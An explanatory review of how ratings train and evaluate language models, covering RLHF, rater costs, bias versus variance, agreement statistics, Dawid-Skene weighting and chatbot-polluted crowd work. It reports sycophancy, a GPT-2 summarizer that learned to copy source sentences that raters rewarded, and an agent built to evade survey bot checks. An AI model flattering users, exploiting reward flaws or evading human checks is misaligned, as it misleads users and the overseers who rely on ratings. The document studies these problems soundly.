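# Annotation Cost, Rating Quality and Evaluation Bias in Language Models

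## How ratings are used, what they cost and how they go wrong

A large language model is a program that generates text. Developers first train it to predict which words come next in a very large body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, makes the model fluent but also prone to repeat whatever is false or harmful in its sources. Developers then adjust the model in post-training, much of which relies on ratings. A rating is a judgement of a model's output, given as a score, a correct/incorrect label or a choice between two answers. The rater may be a crowd worker, an expert, a user of the product or another model. Once training ends, developers collect more ratings to decide whether the new version should replace the old one. A fault that raters share can therefore affect both what the model learns and the test that should catch it.

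### Ratings in training

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing example answers to prompts. The model learned to imitate these answers from a training set of about 13,000 prompts.

For each prompt in a second set of about 33,000, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt with a record of which the rater preferred, so a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers in a pair may be wrong, and that the pair records only that one was better than the other.

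The preference pairs train a reward model, a second model that predicts ratings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r₁ − r₂) over the pairs, where r₁ is the preferred answer's score, r₂ is the other answer's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any gap into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

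In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty for differing greatly from the starting model limits how much the procedure can exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model replaces human raters at this stage, so an answer scores well if it resembles what raters tended to prefer, whatever their reasons.

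This recipe is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have varied it since. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes the growing use of direct preference optimization, which drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes updating ChatGPT with a mix of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

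### Ratings in testing

The simplest test is a set of questions with right answers. A rater marks each output correct or incorrect, and the share of correct outputs is the model's score. Such questions are only part of what people ask for. Ouyang and colleagues labeled about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers as open-ended writing or brainstorming and only about 18% as classification or question answering.

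For open-ended work, developers rely on the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer to another's. Raters clearly preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size, choosing its answer in 85% of comparisons. A win rate of 50% means raters have no overall preference. When two versions are close, a few points above or below 50 determine which one looks better.

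OpenAI says that before it releases a ChatGPT update, staff test the model on fixed evaluation sets for mathematics, coding, chat and other uses, and run safety evaluations. In-house experts also talk to it at length. The company then gives the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns.

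### Raters and the parts of a rating's cost

*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) divides the human workforce into crowd workers, domain experts, and researchers and graduate students. Crowd workers, whom developers hire through firms such as Prolific or Scale AI, are quick, cheap and numerous, but their quality and training vary. Domain experts such as doctors and lawyers give better ratings but are scarce. Researchers and graduate students mostly work on small academic projects. The paper adds language models as another source of ratings, and a language model used this way is called a model judge. Users also provide ratings, without pay, when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down while doing something else.

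The price of a rating covers instructions, time on the item, checking and recruitment, including the recruitment of raters whose work turns out to be unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid raters to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant several people, one particular person, or anyone of a certain kind. Crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 items. Hartmann then dropped raters who did worse than chance on a set of check items and kept the better half of the rest. This discarded 56% of the crowd workers, partly because Hartmann chose to keep only half, and raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable items. Students whom Hartmann recruited for their strong work in linguistics classes cost $68.75 per 100 items, if all their work is counted as usable, and were more accurate on average than the crowd workers.

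Writing instructions for raters costs money before any usable ratings come in. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor, about $500,000 over six weeks, in which the buyer and vendor first agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases. They spend the early weeks on calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. Eckman and colleagues recommend that raters also pass a test on items with known answers before they start.

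Time per item varies widely. Raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models, needed between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per preference pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. For *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (2025), labelling an item took 55 minutes on average, and a more skilled worker spent another 20 minutes verifying it. Developers can also check ratings by buying several for the same item, which multiplies the cost. Ouyang and colleagues paid for only one contractor per comparison in most cases, citing cost.

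Using models as judges avoids most of the recruiting and waiting. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human preference pair at about $1.30, an estimate based on an earlier project's payments to crowd workers. It puts a synthetic pair, which one model writes and another judges, at one to two cents. The size of the gap depends on the model. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowd workers cost £0.41 per item, including platform fees and three ratings. The paper estimates at most $0.0025 per item for a model run on the researchers' own machines, but about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, a top commercial model at the time.

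### Random and systematic error

Random error varies from rating to rating, so its effect on the average shrinks as ratings accumulate. Systematic error, or bias, shifts ratings in the same direction, so it stays in the average however many ratings the developer buys. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear even when it is wrong, illustrates the difference. A distracted rater who occasionally clicks the wrong button will favour flattering and unflattering answers about equally. But if raters generally prefer answers that agree with them, the average will reflect that preference whether the developer collects ten ratings or ten thousand.

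Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, trace rating errors to the item, the rater and the occasion. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is ambiguous enough to mislead a careful reader. A rater without medical knowledge may consistently reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. A tired rater may get an item wrong that they got right the day before. All three sources contributed to the errors in a dataset of 500 sentence pairs that they analysed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, likewise report that inconsistency in two sets of human ratings leaned in one direction. Whether a rater's habit counts as random or systematic depends partly on who else is rating. A harsh rater adds a little scatter as one of two hundred raters with varied standards, but adds a bias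 when rating every item alone.

Either kind of error can only be defined against a correct rating, and Coyne argues that developers often don't settle what makes a rating correct. Raters might be extending the designers' judgement to new cases, giving evidence about some fact, or deciding with some authority on behalf of the public. Disagreeing with the designers is a mistake in the first role but may not be in the third. In practice, developers measure error against a trusted sample, a small set of outputs rated by the best available raters, so they miss any bias those raters share.

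For an average of n ratings with independent errors, the two kinds of error combine as follows:

mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

Bias is the expected gap between the average rating and the truth, and variance measures how widely single ratings scatter. The mean squared error of an average of n ratings is the squared bias plus the variance divided by n, and its square root gives a typical error in percentage points. Spending more money on ratings raises n, which reduces only the variance term.

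Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. Cheap ratings cost $0.10 each and overstate the new version's win rate by 4 percentage points. Expert ratings cost $10 each and have no bias. Each rating is a yes or a no with a variance of 0.25, which assumes a true win rate near 50%. The prices and the bias are made up for illustration.

For $1,000, the developer can buy 10,000 cheap ratings, with a mean squared error of 0.04² + 0.25/10,000 = 0.001625 and a typical error of 4.0 points. The same money buys 100 expert ratings, with a mean squared error of 0.25/100 = 0.0025 and a typical error of 5.0 points. At this budget, the cheap ratings are more accurate despite their bias. At $10,000, the cheap ratings have hardly improved, and the expert ratings are much more accurate.

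| Budget | Cheap ratings | Typical error (points) | Expert ratings | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1,000 | 4.3 | 10 | 15.8 |
| $1,000 | 10,000 | 4.0 | 100 | 5.0 |
| $1,550 | 15,500 | 4.0 | 155 | 4.0 |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 4.0 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

The two options are equally accurate at a budget of about $1,550, where the extra variance of the small expert sample equals the squared bias of the cheap ratings. This budget is very sensitive to the bias because the bias is squared. If the bias were 2 points instead of 4, the cheap ratings would remain more accurate up to about $6,200.

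A large cheap sample also looks more trustworthy than it is. If the two versions are equally good, the 10,000 cheap ratings will show a win rate of about 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 55%. The interval accounts for variance but not bias, so it excludes the true win rate of 50%.

The formula also overstates the benefit of large samples because it assumes independent errors. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a version with an added term for errors that correlate across raters, which does not shrink as n grows. With a variance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.01 between every two ratings, a typical error of about 5 points would remain however many ratings were collected.

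### What agreement can hide

A developer who lacks the truth cannot read off the bias, and usually reports agreement instead: the share of items on which two raters give the same rating. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way choices, so researchers often adjust the figure for chance with Cohen's kappa:

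kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa adjusts agreement for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The adjustment can reverse a ranking, because raters who both favor the same verdict will often agree by luck. On a helpfulness task, Banerjee and colleagues found 80% agreement between two people, with a kappa of 0.58, and 84% between two model judges, with a kappa of only 0.44. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges and found that "85% agreement" with people on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons, corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Their agreement figure leaves out items that people called ties, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

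Kappa does not detect bias either. For example, experts might prefer the new version in 50 of 100 comparisons, and the raters Anna and Ben might each disagree with them on ten. Anna's disagreements are split evenly between the two versions, so she reports a win rate of 50%. Ben's all favour the new version, so he reports 60%. Both agree with the experts 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.8.

Distinguishing Anna from Ben requires counting good outputs marked bad separately from bad outputs marked good. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that a rater marks good, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that a rater marks bad. If an output counts as good when the experts prefer the new version, Anna scores 90% on both measures, while Ben has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 80%.

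The resulting bias also depends on the share of answers that are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a model judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If 50 of 100 answers are correct, the judge will on average pass 45 of those and 15 of the wrong ones, for a score of 60%. If 90% are correct, the average score is 84%. The errors balance only when 75% of the answers are correct. The judge therefore overrates models below that level and underrates models above it, so the true gap of 40 points in this example shrinks to 24.

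Agreement is even weaker evidence when the raters share a fault. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small model judges' scores tracked each other more closely than they tracked people's scores, and both judges scored too high, by 23 and 9.5 points on average. A judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly, and Norman and colleagues found two judges whose judgments were highly repeatable but strongly swayed by the order of the answers.

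### Four ways to spend the money

Some developers and researchers favour buying many cheap ratings because most errors cancel out over a large number of them. Others would buy fewer ratings from better raters, since adding more ratings doesn't remove a bias. Some would give most of the work to model judges, which can cost a cent or less per rating and on some tasks now outperform the people they replace. Others accept cheap ratings, from people or models, as long as the developer also pays for a small trusted sample and uses it to estimate and correct the bias in the cheap ratings.

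## The case for many cheap ratings

People who favour many cheap ratings concede that one crowd worker is less accurate than one expert. They argue that crowd workers tend to make different mistakes from one another, so a handful of them can match the expert for less money. They also argue that a developer can work out from the ratings themselves which workers to trust. Public leaderboards that rank models by visitors' votes depend on similar reasoning.

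### Four crowd workers for one expert

Much of the early evidence comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where anyone could post small tasks for strangers to complete, often for a few cents. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, had MTurk workers repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. The workers scored the emotions in news headlines, scored how similar two words were, judged whether one sentence followed from another, decided which of two events came first, and picked the right meaning of "president" in a paragraph. Ten workers rated each item. The 21,690 ratings cost $25.82, or about a tenth of a cent each.

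On the headlines, a single expert's scores had an average correlation of 0.60 with the other experts' scores, compared with 0.43 for a single worker's. Matching one expert took the averaged scores of four workers, on average, but the number varied by emotion. Anger and sadness took two workers each, joy seven and surprise nine, while even ten workers fell slightly short of one expert on fear.

The other tasks went about as well. The majority vote of ten workers matched the experts' answer on 89.7% of the sentence pairs, where experts agree with one another 91% to 96% of the time. On the word "president", the majority vote differed from the experts' answer on one item out of 177, where the experts had mistakenly classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

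Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the headline scores. For five of the seven scores, it did better when trained on one worker rating per headline than when trained on a single expert's ratings. They suggest that an expert's personal habits affect the whole set of ratings, whereas a set from several workers mixes different people's habits. Both versions of the program predicted badly, though, with average correlations of 0.14 and 0.12, so this is weak evidence about training.

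### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose five raters each mark an output correct or incorrect, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which raters are right. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time therefore produce a correct majority about 84% of the time. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula for 2N + 1 raters who are each right with probability p:

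q = Σ C(2N + 1, i) × p^(2N + 1 − i) × (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to N

Here q is the probability that the majority is right, i is the number of raters who are wrong, and C(2N + 1, i) is the number of ways to choose them.

| Each rater is right | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters | 21 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 35% | 32% | 25% | 17% |
| 60% of the time | 65% | 68% | 75% | 83% |
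| 70% of the time | 78% | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| 90% of the time | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Extra raters add little when each is already very accurate, and they reduce accuracy when each is wrong more often than right. A simple majority vote also counts careless and careful raters equally. If three raters are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, slightly less often than the best rater alone.

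Sheng and colleagues then asked whether someone training a model should pay to re-rate an old item or to rate a new one. They took 12 datasets with known answers, flipped some answers at random to imitate careless raters, and trained a classifier on the result. On one dataset, re-rating old items worked better with 100 items and ratings that were right 60% of the time, while rating new items worked better with 50 items and ratings that were right 80% of the time. The case for repeated ratings was stronger when items were expensive. When obtaining an item cost three times as much as rating it, and ratings were right 60% of the time, taking the majority of five ratings per item beat using a single rating on 11 of the 12 datasets at equal total cost, and tied on the other.

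### Finding the reliable raters without an answer key

A developer would like to give reliable raters more weight, but reliability is hard to see without the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on the same problem in medicine, where several doctors record a patient's history and nobody knows the true facts. Their solution is to start from a guess and improve it in rounds:

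1. Guess the true label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each rater's error rates. For correct/incorrect ratings, this means the rater's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when they barely change.

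The third step can overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two categories, which could be good and bad outputs. Suppose 20% of outputs are good. Raters A and B mark an output good, and rater C marks it bad. The current estimates are that A marks 75% of good outputs and 40% of bad outputs as good. The corresponding rates are 65% and 30% for B, and 90% and 20% for C.

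The probability that an output is good and receives these three ratings is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The probability that it is bad and receives them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The first figure is 11% of the two combined, so the output has an 11% chance of being good, even though two of the three raters marked it good.

The same calculation gives no weight to a rater who clicks at random, because random clicks are equally likely whatever the correct answer is. It can also use the verdicts of a rater who is nearly always wrong by reversing them.

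A developer who has correct answers for some items does not need to guess in the first step. Snow and colleagues estimated each worker's error rates from items that experts had rated, and weighted the votes accordingly. This weighting raised accuracy over a plain majority vote by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence pairs and 3.4 on the order of events.

Passonneau and Carpenter used Dawid and Skene's method to label the meanings of 45 words in roughly 1,000 sentences each. They paid 228 MTurk workers $15,000 for up to 25 ratings per sentence, which came to $0.33 per final label. An earlier project had paid trained students about $0.70 per label, usually with one student per sentence. For 42 of the 45 words, at least 80% of the crowd's final labels had an estimated probability above 0.99. However, those estimates depend on raters making independent errors, and neither project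 had an answer key to check the labels against.

### Learning reliability during training

Dawid and Skene's method needs several ratings of the same item, and developers often buy only one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, get around this by estimating each rater's reliability while they train a language model on the ratings. They keep a record of who gave each rating, and they assume that a rater either follows the right answer, as the model currently predicts it, or guesses. For an item with K possible labels:

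P(rating) = β × P_model(rating) + (1 − β)/K

P_model is the probability that the model assigns to that label, and β is the rater's reliability, from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for a perfect expert. Training adjusts the model and every rater's β together to maximize the probability of the observed ratings. If a rater's choices fit no pattern that the model can learn from everyone's ratings, that rater's β falls and the model learns little from that rater's ratings. One rating per item is enough because the model applies what it learns from each item to other items.

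Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets of real human ratings, keeping only the raters who agreed most and least with the answer key. One task was to decide whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack. With one rating per comment, a model with 250 million parameters reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% after ordinary training on the same ratings and 96.3% after training on correct labels. With all available ratings, REALM reached 93.5%, Dawid and Skene's method 91.6% and majority vote 84.9%. Across the three datasets with raters of mixed quality, REALM beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average. It made almost no difference on the fourth, where the raters were trained and about equally good.

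A developer with an ordinary pool of raters would probably gain less, since keeping only the best and worst raters exaggerates the differences between them. The largest model had 780 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. REALM also estimated reliability poorly when there were only two labels. In one simulation, a rater who was right 90% of the time received a β of 0.28, although the trained model still improved. This is a drawback for preference pairs, where the rater also chooses between two options.

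### When raters make the same mistake

Taking a majority vote helps less if raters' errors are not independent. Suppose one output in five contains a persuasive falsehood that every rater accepts, and each rater is right on 87.5% of the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of five is right 79% of the time, compared with 84% if errors were independent. Adding more raters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%.

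Weighting the raters can make this worse. If an expert who is always right joins a large crowd of such raters, the expert will agree with the crowd's consensus only 80% of the time, because the consensus is wrong on the misleading fifth of the outputs. An ordinary crowd worker, who accepts the same falsehoods, will agree with it about 90% of the time. A developer who starts Dawid and Skene's method from the majority vote would begin by giving the expert less weight than an ordinary crowd worker.

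Adding raters makes a majority vote less accurate on an item that most raters would judge wrongly. If only 40% of raters would judge it correctly, a single rater has a 40% chance of being right, but a majority vote of 21 raters has a 17% chance. A widespread preference for flattering answers could have this effect.

The researchers who developed these methods knew that raters can make correlated errors. Sheng and colleagues expected this of real raters but left it out of their simulations. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which raters tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed with each other more than their accuracy warranted.

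Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated a related failure, in which one rater was right 90% of the time and two were right only 10% of the time. On a set of four-choice questions, a model scored 45% when trained on the raw ratings but 19% when trained on labels from Dawid and Skene's method, because the method treated the two inaccurate raters as reliable. With REALM, the model scored 57%. But in each of their main simulations, at least one rater was right 90% of the time and erred independently of the others, so the results don't show that REALM can correct a bias that all the raters share.

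### Crowd answers that come from models

Platforms usually pay crowd workers by the task, so a worker who passes the task to a chatbot can earn more per hour. Ten workers who consult the same chatbot will tend to repeat its mistakes, which undermines the reason for buying several ratings. The developer could also have paid less by asking the chatbot directly.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers $1 each to summarize the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones, then ran it on the 46 summaries they received. They estimate that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of them, depending on the classifier's confidence threshold. Keystroke records showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked all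 five as human, which fits this estimate.

The sample was small, and summaries are especially easy to hand to a chatbot. Workers may be less tempted to use one when choosing the better of two answers, but a click leaves much less evidence of who or what made the choice. Asking workers not to use models helps only partly. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, cite a follow-up by Veselovsky and others in which up to 24% of workers still used one.

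Since then, models have become able to complete a whole survey by themselves. Survey researchers often include attention checks, such as an instruction to select "completely agree", to catch people who aren't reading. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent that passed nearly all of them. Free models small enough to run on a single computer can also pass. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026), three such models took a test survey 600 times and passed the attention checks built into its questions every time.

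Detecting such answers afterwards is also hard. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that existing detectors did little better than chance on fully automated answers. A method that looks for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

How often this happens on real platforms is a separate question. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that an automated respondent must also build a credible account history and avoid the platform's own checks. One coauthor works for Prolific, a large recruitment platform, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16%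 of 400 responses from MTurk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outside researchers examine its detection tool.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide a better test because they also surveyed 211 people face to face. Of those people, 2.4% failed at least one of five tests for AI. The online failure rate was 6% on Prolific (not significantly higher than face to face), between 8% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on MTurk. Some people may have failed because they copied and pasted text, and the tests can miss people who consult a chatbot but enter the answers themselves. Even so, the choice of platform clearly matters a great deal. MTurk, where Snow and colleagues collected their ratings, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

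### Screening and its cost

The usual reply is that a developer can pick a better platform and screen its workers, most simply by past performance. Passonneau and Carpenter accepted only MTurk workers who had completed 20,000 tasks with 98% approval, and had to block just five of the 228 for poor work. But the person using an account isn't always the one who earned its record. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker accounts.

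Developers can also mix in test questions with known answers and drop the workers who fail them. If one item in ten is a test, each usable rating costs 11% more, not counting the expert's time to write the answer key or the work of dropped workers. Dropping workers can cost far more than the tests. In Hartmann's pronoun study, it more than doubled the price of crowd ratings. Because test questions measure accuracy, a capable chatbot will often pass them.

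Tests of whether a respondent is human are cheap by comparison. In a trial for *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 managers could read a value hidden in a moving image, and they took 11 seconds on average. At $15 an hour, that costs less than five cents per person. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a comparison from *Mission Possible*, by Celebi, Exley and colleagues, in which 98% of Prolific respondents and 17% of AI agents passed a video-based check.

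Such tests work best while they are secret. Zhang and colleagues asked one expert, who knew all their tests, to build an agent that could get past them. The final version was never caught, although the expert did not try to beat one of the five tests because that would have broken a browser's terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it would have lost money. This financial deterrent is weaker for better-paid work. A $10 expert rating would more than cover the agent's cost, which may fall as models become cheaper.

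The most reliable check is to watch raters work, in person or on a video call. Rilla and colleagues consider live, supervised sessions the strongest form of verification but warn that they take far more staff time. A supervisor paid the same wage as the raters adds 25% to the wage bill when watching four at once and doubles it when watching only one.

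## The case for fewer ratings from better-paid raters

It is expensive to hire raters with relevant skills, train them and monitor their work. The extra money goes partly to higher pay and partly to the time raters and their managers spend. Supporters of buying fewer, better ratings think this is money well spent, because a crowd of raters will make errors in the same direction if they misunderstand a task, lack the knowledge for it or rush through it.

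### Raters who rewarded copying

Two OpenAI projects on summarizing text helped establish this view. In the first, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Raters from Scale AI picked the best of four summaries of each text, and the largest training runs used 60,000 of these choices. The researchers supplied a short list of criteria and about 100 worked examples. Scale mixed in test items and dropped raters who did badly on them. The model trained while the ratings came in, so raters had to respond quickly.

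The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summary 55% of the time on posts and 60% on articles.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. First, they had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. They checked 30 summaries from each model for each of two kinds of text. The copying model had 26 and 29 accurate summaries, while a model that had learned to imitate human summaries had 8 and 19. Second, they suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. Scale's test items could not reveal this habit if the trusted raters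 who set the answers shared it.

The raters may have shared a misunderstanding of what the researchers considered a good summary. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, two researchers agreed 61% of the time and two raters 46%, but a researcher and a rater agreed only 38% of the time. Random choices would match 25% of the time. The gap between 46% and 38% is small enough to be chance. Buying more ratings did not clearly help. The model trained on 60,000 ratings beat the one trained on 30,000 in 62% of comparisons on news articles, but in only 40% on Reddit posts.

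### Slower work under closer supervision

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again on Reddit posts and managed the raters much more closely. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early raters and wrote detailed instructions. They then hired raters through Upwork, a freelancing website, and two labelling companies. During their paid training, new raters sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

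The rating was slower too. Raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters and show them where they disagreed. Raters could ask questions in a chat room, during office hours and sometimes on video calls, and the researchers dismissed the weakest performers. They also collected ratings in large batches between rounds of training, which left time for these checks.

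On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the new ratings to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. The models trained on ratings shared about as much wording with the original posts as the models trained only to imitate, so they had not simply learned to copy.

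The improvement can't be attributed to better ratings alone, because the researchers also used larger models and changed the training algorithm. They collected about 65,000 comparisons, slightly more than in the largest runs of the earlier project. The work took thousands of hours, which implies roughly two minutes or more per comparison, and a great deal of the researchers' own time.

Two of their findings complicate the case for better raters. First, the earlier raters may have been less wrong than they seemed. On news articles, the closely supervised raters also preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. In 20 of the 143 comparisons the researchers examined, the raters strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of those 20, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that was not in the article.

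Second, stricter selection after the initial screening did not help. Leaving out ratings from workers who agreed less with the others did not improve the reward model, and leaving out low-confidence ratings made it worse. Taking the most common answer of three raters, by contrast, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually bought one rating per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

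OpenAI used similar methods for InstructGPT. Because some prompts touched on controversial or sensitive topics, Ouyang and colleagues gave applicants a screening test and hired those who did well. They trained the new raters, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. For comparison, they also hired a group from the same suppliers without testing them. These unscreened raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened raters, so the test didn't raise agreement. It may still have improved the ratings in ways that agreement doesn't measure.

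OpenAI trained *WebGPT* (2021) to answer questions by searching the web. It hired contractors through Upwork and Surge AI, a company that supplies human data, to answer questions as examples for the model and to compare pairs of answers. OpenAI built the rating software and managed most of the work. People involved later said that it was hard to get highly competent contractors for a steady number of hours, and that a small fraction of the contractors produced most of the data. One estimated that collecting data had taken about 60% of the team's effort.

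### Translators who reversed a ranking

Better raters are most valuable when they change a decision. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested whether they would do so in machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They had professional translators re-rate human and machine translations from a 2020 competition run by WMT, an annual conference.

The professionals marked each error in a passage, usually a single sentence, and classed it as major or minor. A major error counts 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation slip 0.1. A passage too garbled to analyse scores 25, and lower scores are better. A sentence with one major mistranslation and two minor clumsy expressions would score 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The researchers tested weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it separated the systems well and gave a stable ranking.

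The competition's crowd workers for Chinese-to-English translation ranked a human translation last of nine. The professionals ranked the same translation above all eight machine systems. Both groups agreed on the best machine, but the professionals ranked the crowd's second-place system seventh of the eight. Overall, the two rankings were negatively correlated.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise because the rating method changed along with the raters. The competition's crowd workers compared each translation with a human one, while the professionals worked from the Chinese text. Freitag and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers and a separate group of professionals to rate the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowd workers gave the two human translations 5.03 and 5.09 and the machine translations between 4.83 and 5.11, so the human and machine translations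 looked about equally good. The professionals gave the human translations 4.29 and 4.34 and the machine translations between 3.89 and 4.03.

Each of these averages covers 2,000 passages, so random error can explain very little of the extra point the crowd gave the machines. The professionals' scores can be wrong too, but the two groups of professionals used different methods and mostly produced the same ranking.

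Expertise alone wasn't enough, however. For English-to-German translation, the competition had used researchers and translators instead of a crowd, but they still ranked one deliberately paraphrased human translation last of ten. Freitag's professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think that marking specific errors stops raters from penalizing a translation just because it isn't literal.

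The professionals also had to rate a lot of text. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a ranking close to their own would need 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English, or about 9,500 and 37,000 ratings for ten systems. A developer can get more from a fixed number of ratings by having raters score three consecutive sentences from each of many documents, instead of longer passages from a few, and by using the same sentences for every system.

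### Untrained readers and machine-written text

Crowd workers can miss faults in ordinary English prose as well. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 MTurk workers to judge whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a model. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when it was GPT-3. They were about as confident in both cases.

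Failing to recognize a model's writing isn't necessarily a rating error, because a model may write as well as a person. It is more worrying that the workers, when explaining their judgments, mentioned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, nearly twice as often as content. GPT-3 wrote fluently, and its mistakes tended to be in the content. Workers who judge answers this way would tend to favour a polished answer with a factual error over a clumsy but correct one.

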